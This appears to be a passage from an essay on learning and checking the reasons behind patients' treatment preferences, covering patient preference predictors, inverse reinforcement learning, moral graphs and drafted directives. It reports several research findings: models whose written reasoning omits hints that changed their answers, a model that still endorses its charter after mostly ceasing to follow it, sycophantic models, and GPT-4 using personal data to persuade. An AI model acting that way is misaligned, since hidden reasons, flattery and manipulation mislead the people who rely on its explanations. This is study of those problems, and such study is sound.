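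They add that such predictions are accurate only if the same properties keep motivating the person in the new situation, and often they don't. A dinner guest may take the second-largest slice of cake because taking the largest would be rude, and eat the largest at home. Frank might care less about the savings when he is dying, or more, so knowing his reason improves the prediction but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

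Like Teresa and Frank, language models can learn the same choices and later choose differently because they learned different reasons. For *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a commitment to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

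The effect is fragile, though. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a larger model to choose crews for trading ships by the rules of a charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced just 164 of the examples with ones in which the two conflicted and the most profitable crew was chosen, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Language models are not patients, but the result suggests that a few choices in which a patient's possible reasons conflict can reveal more about what moves her than hundreds in which they agree.

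### Better assumptions about error

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people's mistakes are not arbitrary, so a system that knew how people go wrong could correct for it. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods assume that people always choose the best option, choose noisily as in the formula above, or follow a related model for sequences of choices. Even perfect knowledge of someone's optimal behaviour doesn't single out her reward function, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* uses a noisy-choice assumption to get round this. Noisy choices can show how much better one option is than another, as well as which is best, because a person picks a close second more often than a distant one.

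A person's systematic mistakes can also reveal her preferences, if the observer knows what those mistakes are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two prizes close to a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she wants.

A system that makes the wrong assumption about a person's biases can misread their reasons. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows students will say that he underestimated the work. A system that assumed he was giving too much weight to immediate pleasures might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could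 do it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's errors from data along with their values. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still had to assume either that the person was close to optimal or that they already knew her goals in some tasks. In tests with simulated agents on navigation problems, learning the errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned so imprecisely that the loss in accuracy outweighed this benefit. The researchers concluded that systems would need to combine learning from data with knowledge of human biases.

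A patient's errors may also change as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most earlier work assumes a person behaves in a fixed way, and it studies people who are still finding out what they like. A patient's first refusal of dialysis may show only that she didn't yet know what dialysis was like.

### More and better records

Frank's case suggests another reply, which is to watch people in a wider range of situations. A single choice made when treatment was free would have distinguished him from Teresa. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that, if someone acts in environments that differ enough, the rewards a system infers will carry over to new environments, even if the system can't identify those rewards completely. The proof assumes that the system's model of how the person chooses is right, so Armstrong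 and Mindermann's result still applies. But if the assumptions hold, observing someone in more varied situations helps more than observing more choices in similar ones.

Hospital records have little of the necessary variety, and they leave things out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) warns that health data often lack something the decision-maker could see at the time, which can make a good decision look like a mistake and mislead the system about the person's goals. If Frank refused a scan the week his daughter lost her job, the record shows only the refusal. A person can also miss something that is in the record. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention, who may cross an icy patch because they are watching the traffic cones. A system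 that assumed they had noticed everything could infer that they find driving on ice rewarding.

An unconscious patient cannot make further choices, so a system may be left with several explanations that fit her past ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about forecasting what AI systems will do, works out which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. A preference predictor could likewise give a separate prediction for each explanation. For Frank, it would report an 88% chance of refusal if he had refused on principle and a 27% chance if he had been worried about money. His family might well know which reason he had.

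### Asking why

The most direct way to learn people's reasons is to ask for them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training for each task, the larger cube was always the same color, so a preference for that color explained the comparisons between clips as well as a preference for size did. The researchers added a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits each clip's score into a part related to the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the system to explain the choice using only the first part.

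They then swapped the colors. On the task of picking up the cube, a system trained on comparisons alone identified the preferred clip 54% of the time, and the best version trained with reasons did so 82% of the time. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 78%, while adding more comparisons without reasons helped very little. When the system worked from camera images, training on comparisons alone gave 17%, far worse than guessing, because the system was choosing by color. However, a program generated all the preferences and reasons, so every reason was true and relevant, which can't be expected of reasons people give.

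Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of robot paths, which people labeled with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs with the reward learned from people, and in 67.5% with only the task reward. That gain comes from the comparisons and the reasons together. By late 2026, researchers had good evidence that reasons help in simple simulated tasks, but almost none about decisions as serious as Frank's.

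Asking people for their reasons replaces an assumption about how they choose with one about how well they report their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. People also hide their reasons. Frank might not want his children to know he is worrying about their money, so he might tell them he is leaving the decision in God's hands. A system that believed him would treat him like Teresa.

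A question about a changed situation is often safer than one about motives. Frank can easily answer "Would you still refuse if it cost your family nothing?" without admitting to anything. Rid and Wendler could include such questions in the survey for their predictor. The answers would show how many refusals depend on money, but to find out whether Frank's does, somebody has to ask him while he can still answer.

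## Can a system learn and act on the reasons a person endorses?

Suppose somebody does ask Frank, and he answers that he would accept a ventilator if it cost his family nothing. To act on his answer, a system has to store the reason along with the choice, apply it to situations nobody asked him about, and let him correct it. Few designs do all of this. Designs differ most in when they let the person approve the result, and some never do.

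### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would predict what these hypothetical people would endorse and act on their wishes where they converge, without asking actual people for approval along the way.

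The idea has some appeal for a single patient. Jane got a mistaken view of Catholic teaching from her friend. A stand-in that copied that view would choose the ventilator, while one that asked what she would want if she were better informed would probably refuse it. But like Broström's appeal to choices made under favorable conditions, the idea would let her son, or a machine's developers, claim that she would have come to agree with them.

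Yudkowsky's definition includes one safeguard, that wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Jane's views about how her wishes are extrapolated would therefore count too. She might not want anyone to act on opinions she would have reached only after years of studying theology. But the AI would have to work out those views as well, so she still wouldn't get to say yes or no.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, whose wishes an AI would guess by watching them and simulating what they might want. That objection fits inverse reinforcement learning better, since the definition of coherent extrapolated volition doesn't specify what evidence the AI may use. Their other objection, that it is unclear how an AI would do any of this, is harder to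 answer. In Broström's terms, coherent extrapolated volition could serve as a measure of whether a decision was right, but it is not yet a tool for reaching one.

### Preferences as the product of reasons

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. Most alignment methods treat preferences as an adequate stand-in for those values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a mistake, because people form their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, which a ranking of options leaves out. The paper calls for systems that model this process.

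One account divides a decision into three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by each of her values separately. She then *commensurates* the results, weighing them against one another in the situation at hand, and finally *decides*. Frank, for example, would evaluate the ventilator by its cost to his family and by his chance of recovery. If an insurer paid, only the first evaluation would change.

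Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle which option she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, without being indifferent between them. A system that gives each option a single score can't represent this, because equal scores imply indifference and unequal scores imply a preference. If Jane never ranked her independence against her duty to accept the life God gave her, a system that allows for unranked options could report that she hadn't, instead of inventing a ranking.

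Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest joining language models to older formal methods of reasoning. One of these, *abstract argumentation*, takes a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which, and computes the sets that can stand together. Jane's daughter might enter three:

- A: Jane should refuse the ventilator, because it would burden her heavily for little benefit.
- B: Catholics must accept any treatment that might save their lives.
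- C: The Church allows patients to refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C and rejects B. That removes the only objection to A, so the program accepts A too. If the daughter had instead entered Jane's independence and her duty as two arguments that attack each other, the program would return two defensible sets of arguments without choosing between them. Anyone in the family could follow these steps and dispute them. The difficulty is that someone has to turn Jane's life into a list of arguments, and a missing argument can reverse the result.

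Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should aim to meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake, rather than to satisfy preferences. A good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend that one is best. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others. They point out that much current training already relies on standards like these, since people who compare two answers from a language model usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy.

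Here people give their endorsement twice, when society agrees on the standards and when the user makes the hard choices. This would suit Jill, who can think about her chemotherapy, but it would help Jane less. Surrogates already have agreed standards for their role, which require her children to work out what she would have wanted. A good assistant could lay out her values and the conflict between them, but it couldn't then hand the choice back to her.

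### Value cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues built and tested a way of collecting values directly. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and that matter to her beyond getting the choice made. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects what she cares about.

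In their study, OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult message. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6. When a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about a real choice she had made and what she had attended to in making it. It then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of those things, which she could edit until she was satisfied. 97% of participants ended with a card.

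An interview like this might have helped Jane. Her daughter couldn't tell whether Jane valued not being a burden or only dreaded being one. Klingefjord and colleagues instruct the model to check whether a person sees attending to something as part of living well or merely as a means to something else, which is close to Watson's distinction between valuing and wanting. If somebody had asked Jane at 75, she might have said proudly that she looked for ways to leave her children free, or she might have said that she just couldn't stand being washed by other people.

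To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about a fictional person who moved from living by one value to living by another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. They call the resulting network a *moral graph*. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to votes for a value that itself beat other well-supported values.

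Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, took part for a median of 15 minutes each. The result was 85 distinct values and 100 arrows between them, with only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Ranking the values by PageRank moved the one most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion towards the top, although nobody had told the system that these women knew more about abortion. But that value appeared in only about 13 of their 60 conversations (22%), so this is thin evidence that the method finds expertise.

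A person endorses her values more actively here than in any design that works from her past behaviour, because she reads the card and corrects it. Once the card is in the graph, though, other people decide whether her value guides the model. That is reasonable for a chatbot that advises millions, but a stand-in for one patient would need a graph made from her own changes of mind. Alice's P4 would have repeated her old church's view because she had expressed it so often. With her own graph, she could have recorded that she once lived by that teaching, now doubted it, and regarded the doubt as progress, and that one arrow would have outweighed hundreds of old messages.

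Klingefjord and colleagues collected values but left training a model on them for later. Since then, researchers have made more progress at getting reasons into systems than at checking those reasons with the people concerned. By 2026 some had trained language models on documents that explain why a preference is right, as in the cheese experiment, and others had attached reasons to the comparisons from which robots learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, so a measure of how well a system satisfies those preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that gets compliance by changing what they want.

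### Giving the answer back to the patient

Several medical proposals let the patient correct the system while she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve, perhaps with her family. Milian and Bhattacharyya propose something similar for living wills.

A draft could also settle whether a patient's choice reflects her deeper values, which no prediction can. Earp and colleagues now say that a P4 should predict the treatment that fits those values, even if she would choose something else, so a morbid fear of needles wouldn't rule out a drip. But the usual tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, so a P4 that set the fear aside would count as wrong. A patient who reads "no injections" in her own draft can say whether she means it.

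Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could draft advance directives, partly in answer to critics who would rather spend the money on advance care planning. They reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. That evidence also counts against their own suggestion, because doctors would still have to find, read and apply a directive drafted by a P4. Drafting would help people complete the forms, but it would not make doctors more likely to consult them.

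Funer and Hempeler would use predictions more modestly, as prompts within planning. They describe a "resuscitation decision algorithm" that shows a user what share of people like her would want resuscitation, provided the chance of leaving hospital alive was above 30%. She can accept this, reject it or use it to work out why she differs. Other tools need no prediction. A website called PREPARE for Your Care takes people through their values and wishes, and the DiAD app simulates future health states so that users can say how they would feel about living in them. A review of web-based programs reported that users were satisfied, knew more and documented more. A review of American planning apps was less favourable, calling them "limited in both quality and scope".

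In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani proposes replacing the P4 with a *Patient Preference Retriever*, which would search the patient's messages and records for quotations by meaning. Software would cut these texts into short passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a doctor typed a question, a language model would turn it into two statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its opposite, and the software would fetch the passages closest to each.

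Marchegiani prefers this to a P4 partly because fine-tuning removes the information about when Jane wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. To train for longer on the important passages, developers would already have to know which ones those are, and could show them to the family. In a footnote, Marchegiani accepts that a P4 might be more accurate, but thinks the gain would have to be large to justify losing access to the sources.

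The search can also miss a person's reasons, because it finds passages that resemble the question and reasons often don't. What Jane told a friend about nursing her mother-in-law may not mention ventilators or brain damage. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer, bound to confidentiality, could go through the results before the family sees them. Such a reviewer might notice gaps as well as secrets. Running the search while the patient is well would be better still, because she could delete what she no longer believes, explain what she meant and add what the search missed. The quotations would then have her endorsement, which they otherwise lack, since someone who remarks on a news story to a friend isn't instructing a doctor.

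The agent that Sim and colleagues tested with 15 people aged 40 and over comes closest to a working version of these ideas. Participants chose what mattered to them in daily life and what medical care should achieve, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each case whether they would want resuscitation. The agent recommended a decision and gave its reasons only after they had decided. Participants said whether they agreed and what the agent had overlooked, and the researchers added these comments to the instructions for the next round.

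The discussions afterwards brought out reasons that no questionnaire would have found. One widow knew that resuscitation often fails but wanted it in most of the scenarios, so that her children would feel they had tried. She hardly cared what would happen to her own body. A system that knew only her choices would probably infer that she was determined to live.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where endorsement enters |
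|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whatever shows how people think and what they want | Action by an AI | Only as a prediction |
| Role-based assistant | Agreed standards, plus the user's values | Help and advice | Society agrees the standards, and the user makes hard choices |
| Moral graph | Interviews, then votes on stories | Values ranked by situation | Each person approves her card, and others vote on it |
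| Drafted directive | Personal data | A draft for signature | She edits and signs it |
| Retriever | Her messages and records | Dated quotations | Nowhere, unless she sees them while she has capacity |
| Planning agent | Stated values, ratings and comments | A recommendation with reasons | She agrees or disagrees, case by case |

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Any design that gives reasons can give the wrong ones. If a P4 predicts that Jane would refuse because of her faith, her children can tell whether that sounds like her, but not whether the model would have given the same answer for an 84-year-old woman with no faith.

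*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how often *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer, mention something that changed their answer. The researchers added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old by now, and the rates may well differ in newer ones. If Jane's file contained a hospital manager's note about the price of intensive care, the note could change the recommendation of a model that behaved like these two, and the model's explanation would usually leave it out.

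Similarly, the model in the trading-ship experiment kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it. Anyone who had interviewed the model about its values would have missed the change.

Suppose Jane's drafted directive gives a reason for refusing ventilators that played no part in producing the draft. How much this matters depends on whether she can still respond. If she agrees with the reason after reading it and thinking about it, it becomes hers, and how the software arrived at the draft no longer matters. People also sometimes find the reason for a decision after making it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some psychologists doubt that reasons usually cause people's actions, but that reasons can still justify them. If Jane is unconscious, nobody can adopt the reason on her behalf, and her family may mistake it for evidence of her own reasons.

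The designs fail this test at different points. The retriever gives no reasons, only quotations that anyone can look up, but its choice of quotations can mislead. In abstract argumentation, the stated steps are the ones that produced the result, because the program has no others. The doubt is then about whether Jane's remarks were translated accurately into arguments, especially if a language model did the translating. A moral graph lets readers trace a value back to the people who expressed it, but it doesn't show that a chatbot citing the value was following it.

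A hospital can check a stated reason much as developers could test a P4 by reversing Jane's letter. If the model's output gives her faith as the decisive reason, staff can delete everything about her faith and see whether the answer changes. This is easy with a system like Sim and colleagues' agent, which receives the person's information along with each question. A P4 would have to be retrained without the deleted material, which is impractical at a bedside.

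### Approval that the system helped to produce

Sim and colleagues reported 86.7% agreement, or 65 of 75 cases, but the individual answers they list show that the agent's recommendation matched what the participant had already chosen in only 56 cases, or 75%. In the other 19, the agent recommended the opposite of what participants had just said they wanted. Participants kept their own choice in ten of those cases and sided with the agent in nine.

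Those nine participants may have learned something, or they may have been swayed by a fluent explanation. Sim and colleagues think the agent's detailed reasoning may have helped people reflect, and one participant said that "the bot was training me" to plan properly. Another complained that the agent was "very agreeable" and never challenged him. The nine participants' answers would look the same in either case, and a study of 15 people with no later follow-up can't show which happened.

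Agreeableness is a problem because people like it. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. Anyone who judges a system by how often users approve of it will therefore tend to mistake flattery for a good understanding of those users.

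A system can also use what it knows about a person to change her mind. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without those facts, its lead could have been due to chance. A P4 would have much more information about Jane, including years of her emails.

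Signing a drafted directive can make its errors harder to catch, because doctors would treat an unsigned prediction as a guess and a signed directive as the patient's decision. Suppose a P4 drafts directives for 1,000 people and gets 700 right. If people notice and correct only half of the 300 errors, which is roughly how often Sim and colleagues' participants held out, 850 of the signed directives match what the signers would have chosen unaided. That is better than 700, but doctors would have less reason to question the other 150. Some of those 150 people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and nobody would know which.

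The moral graph has the same weakness at the point where people vote. GPT-4 wrote each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. An easy test would be to show other participants an equally well-told story in which somebody moves the opposite way. If they approve of that one too, the arrow in the graph reflects the storytelling. Although 89% of participants called their value's position in the graph fair, this doesn't settle the question, because they gave that answer at the end of the same process.

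Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn more generally that an AI that aims to satisfy whatever someone currently prefers may shift her preferences in undesirable ways. Aiming at what she would want if better informed deals with mistakes, like the one Jane's friend talked her into, but not with every change. If a woman moves in with her daughter and comes to enjoy being looked after, her new preference is neither better nor worse informed than the old one, and as with adaptive preferences, her contentment doesn't show whether the change was good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a good assistant support legitimate change and avoid manipulation, but they concede that it is not obvious how to draw the line.

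### When a person's approval still counts

Approval by someone with capacity can be both a decision and evidence of what she cares about. As a decision, it doesn't have to be free of influence. Daughters, priests and doctors all influence what people decide, and nobody cancels a directive because the patient's sister talked her into it. It fails as a decision if somebody deceived or coerced her. As evidence, it is much easier to undermine. A stand-in can learn something about Jane from her approval of a draft only if she would have objected to a draft that was wrong for her. A bus company's market share lacks this sensitivity as evidence that its bus caused an accident, because the share would be the same if another company's bus had caused it.

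Five conditions would make that more likely:

1. She says what she wants, and why, before she sees the system's answer. Sim and colleagues did this, which is the only reason anyone can count the nine reversals.
2. She sees what the answer rests on, in her own dated words where possible, and approves the reason as well as the option. If the reason later turns out to be false, her doctors will know which part of the directive is in doubt.
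3. She hears a serious case for the other option. A system could supply it, as long as it argues equally well whichever option it has recommended.
4. She gives the same answer some weeks later, when the conversation has faded. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.
5. Whoever runs the system gains nothing from her answer. A hospital short of beds shouldn't be drafting refusals of intensive care, and a company that earns more from satisfied users has a reason to build a flatterer.

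Few people would go through all of this for every form, and they don't need to. It is worth the trouble when someone refuses life-saving treatment or gives a standing instruction that lets an agent speak in their name. For smaller matters, such as a limit on the grocery bill, they can see the results each week and change their mind.

Developers could also test a drafting system before patients rely on it. They would ask volunteers for their wishes, then give half of them a draft that follows those wishes and the other half a draft that reverses one, with equally good explanations. If volunteers accept the reversed drafts nearly as often, approval is almost no evidence that the system's drafts match people's wishes, however many people sign. The volunteers would have to know that the exercise was hypothetical and be told about the reversals afterwards, because a real patient who signed a reversed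 draft would be bound by it.

That is also why the checks have to come before the signature. If Jane had signed a refusal of treatment drafted by software at 80, with capacity and without being deceived, her doctors would have to follow it, just as they would if a solicitor had drafted it. If she had only tapped "agree" at the end of a friendly conversation with a chatbot, her children could consider that along with everything else they knew about her, and should ask what the chatbot had said before she agreed.
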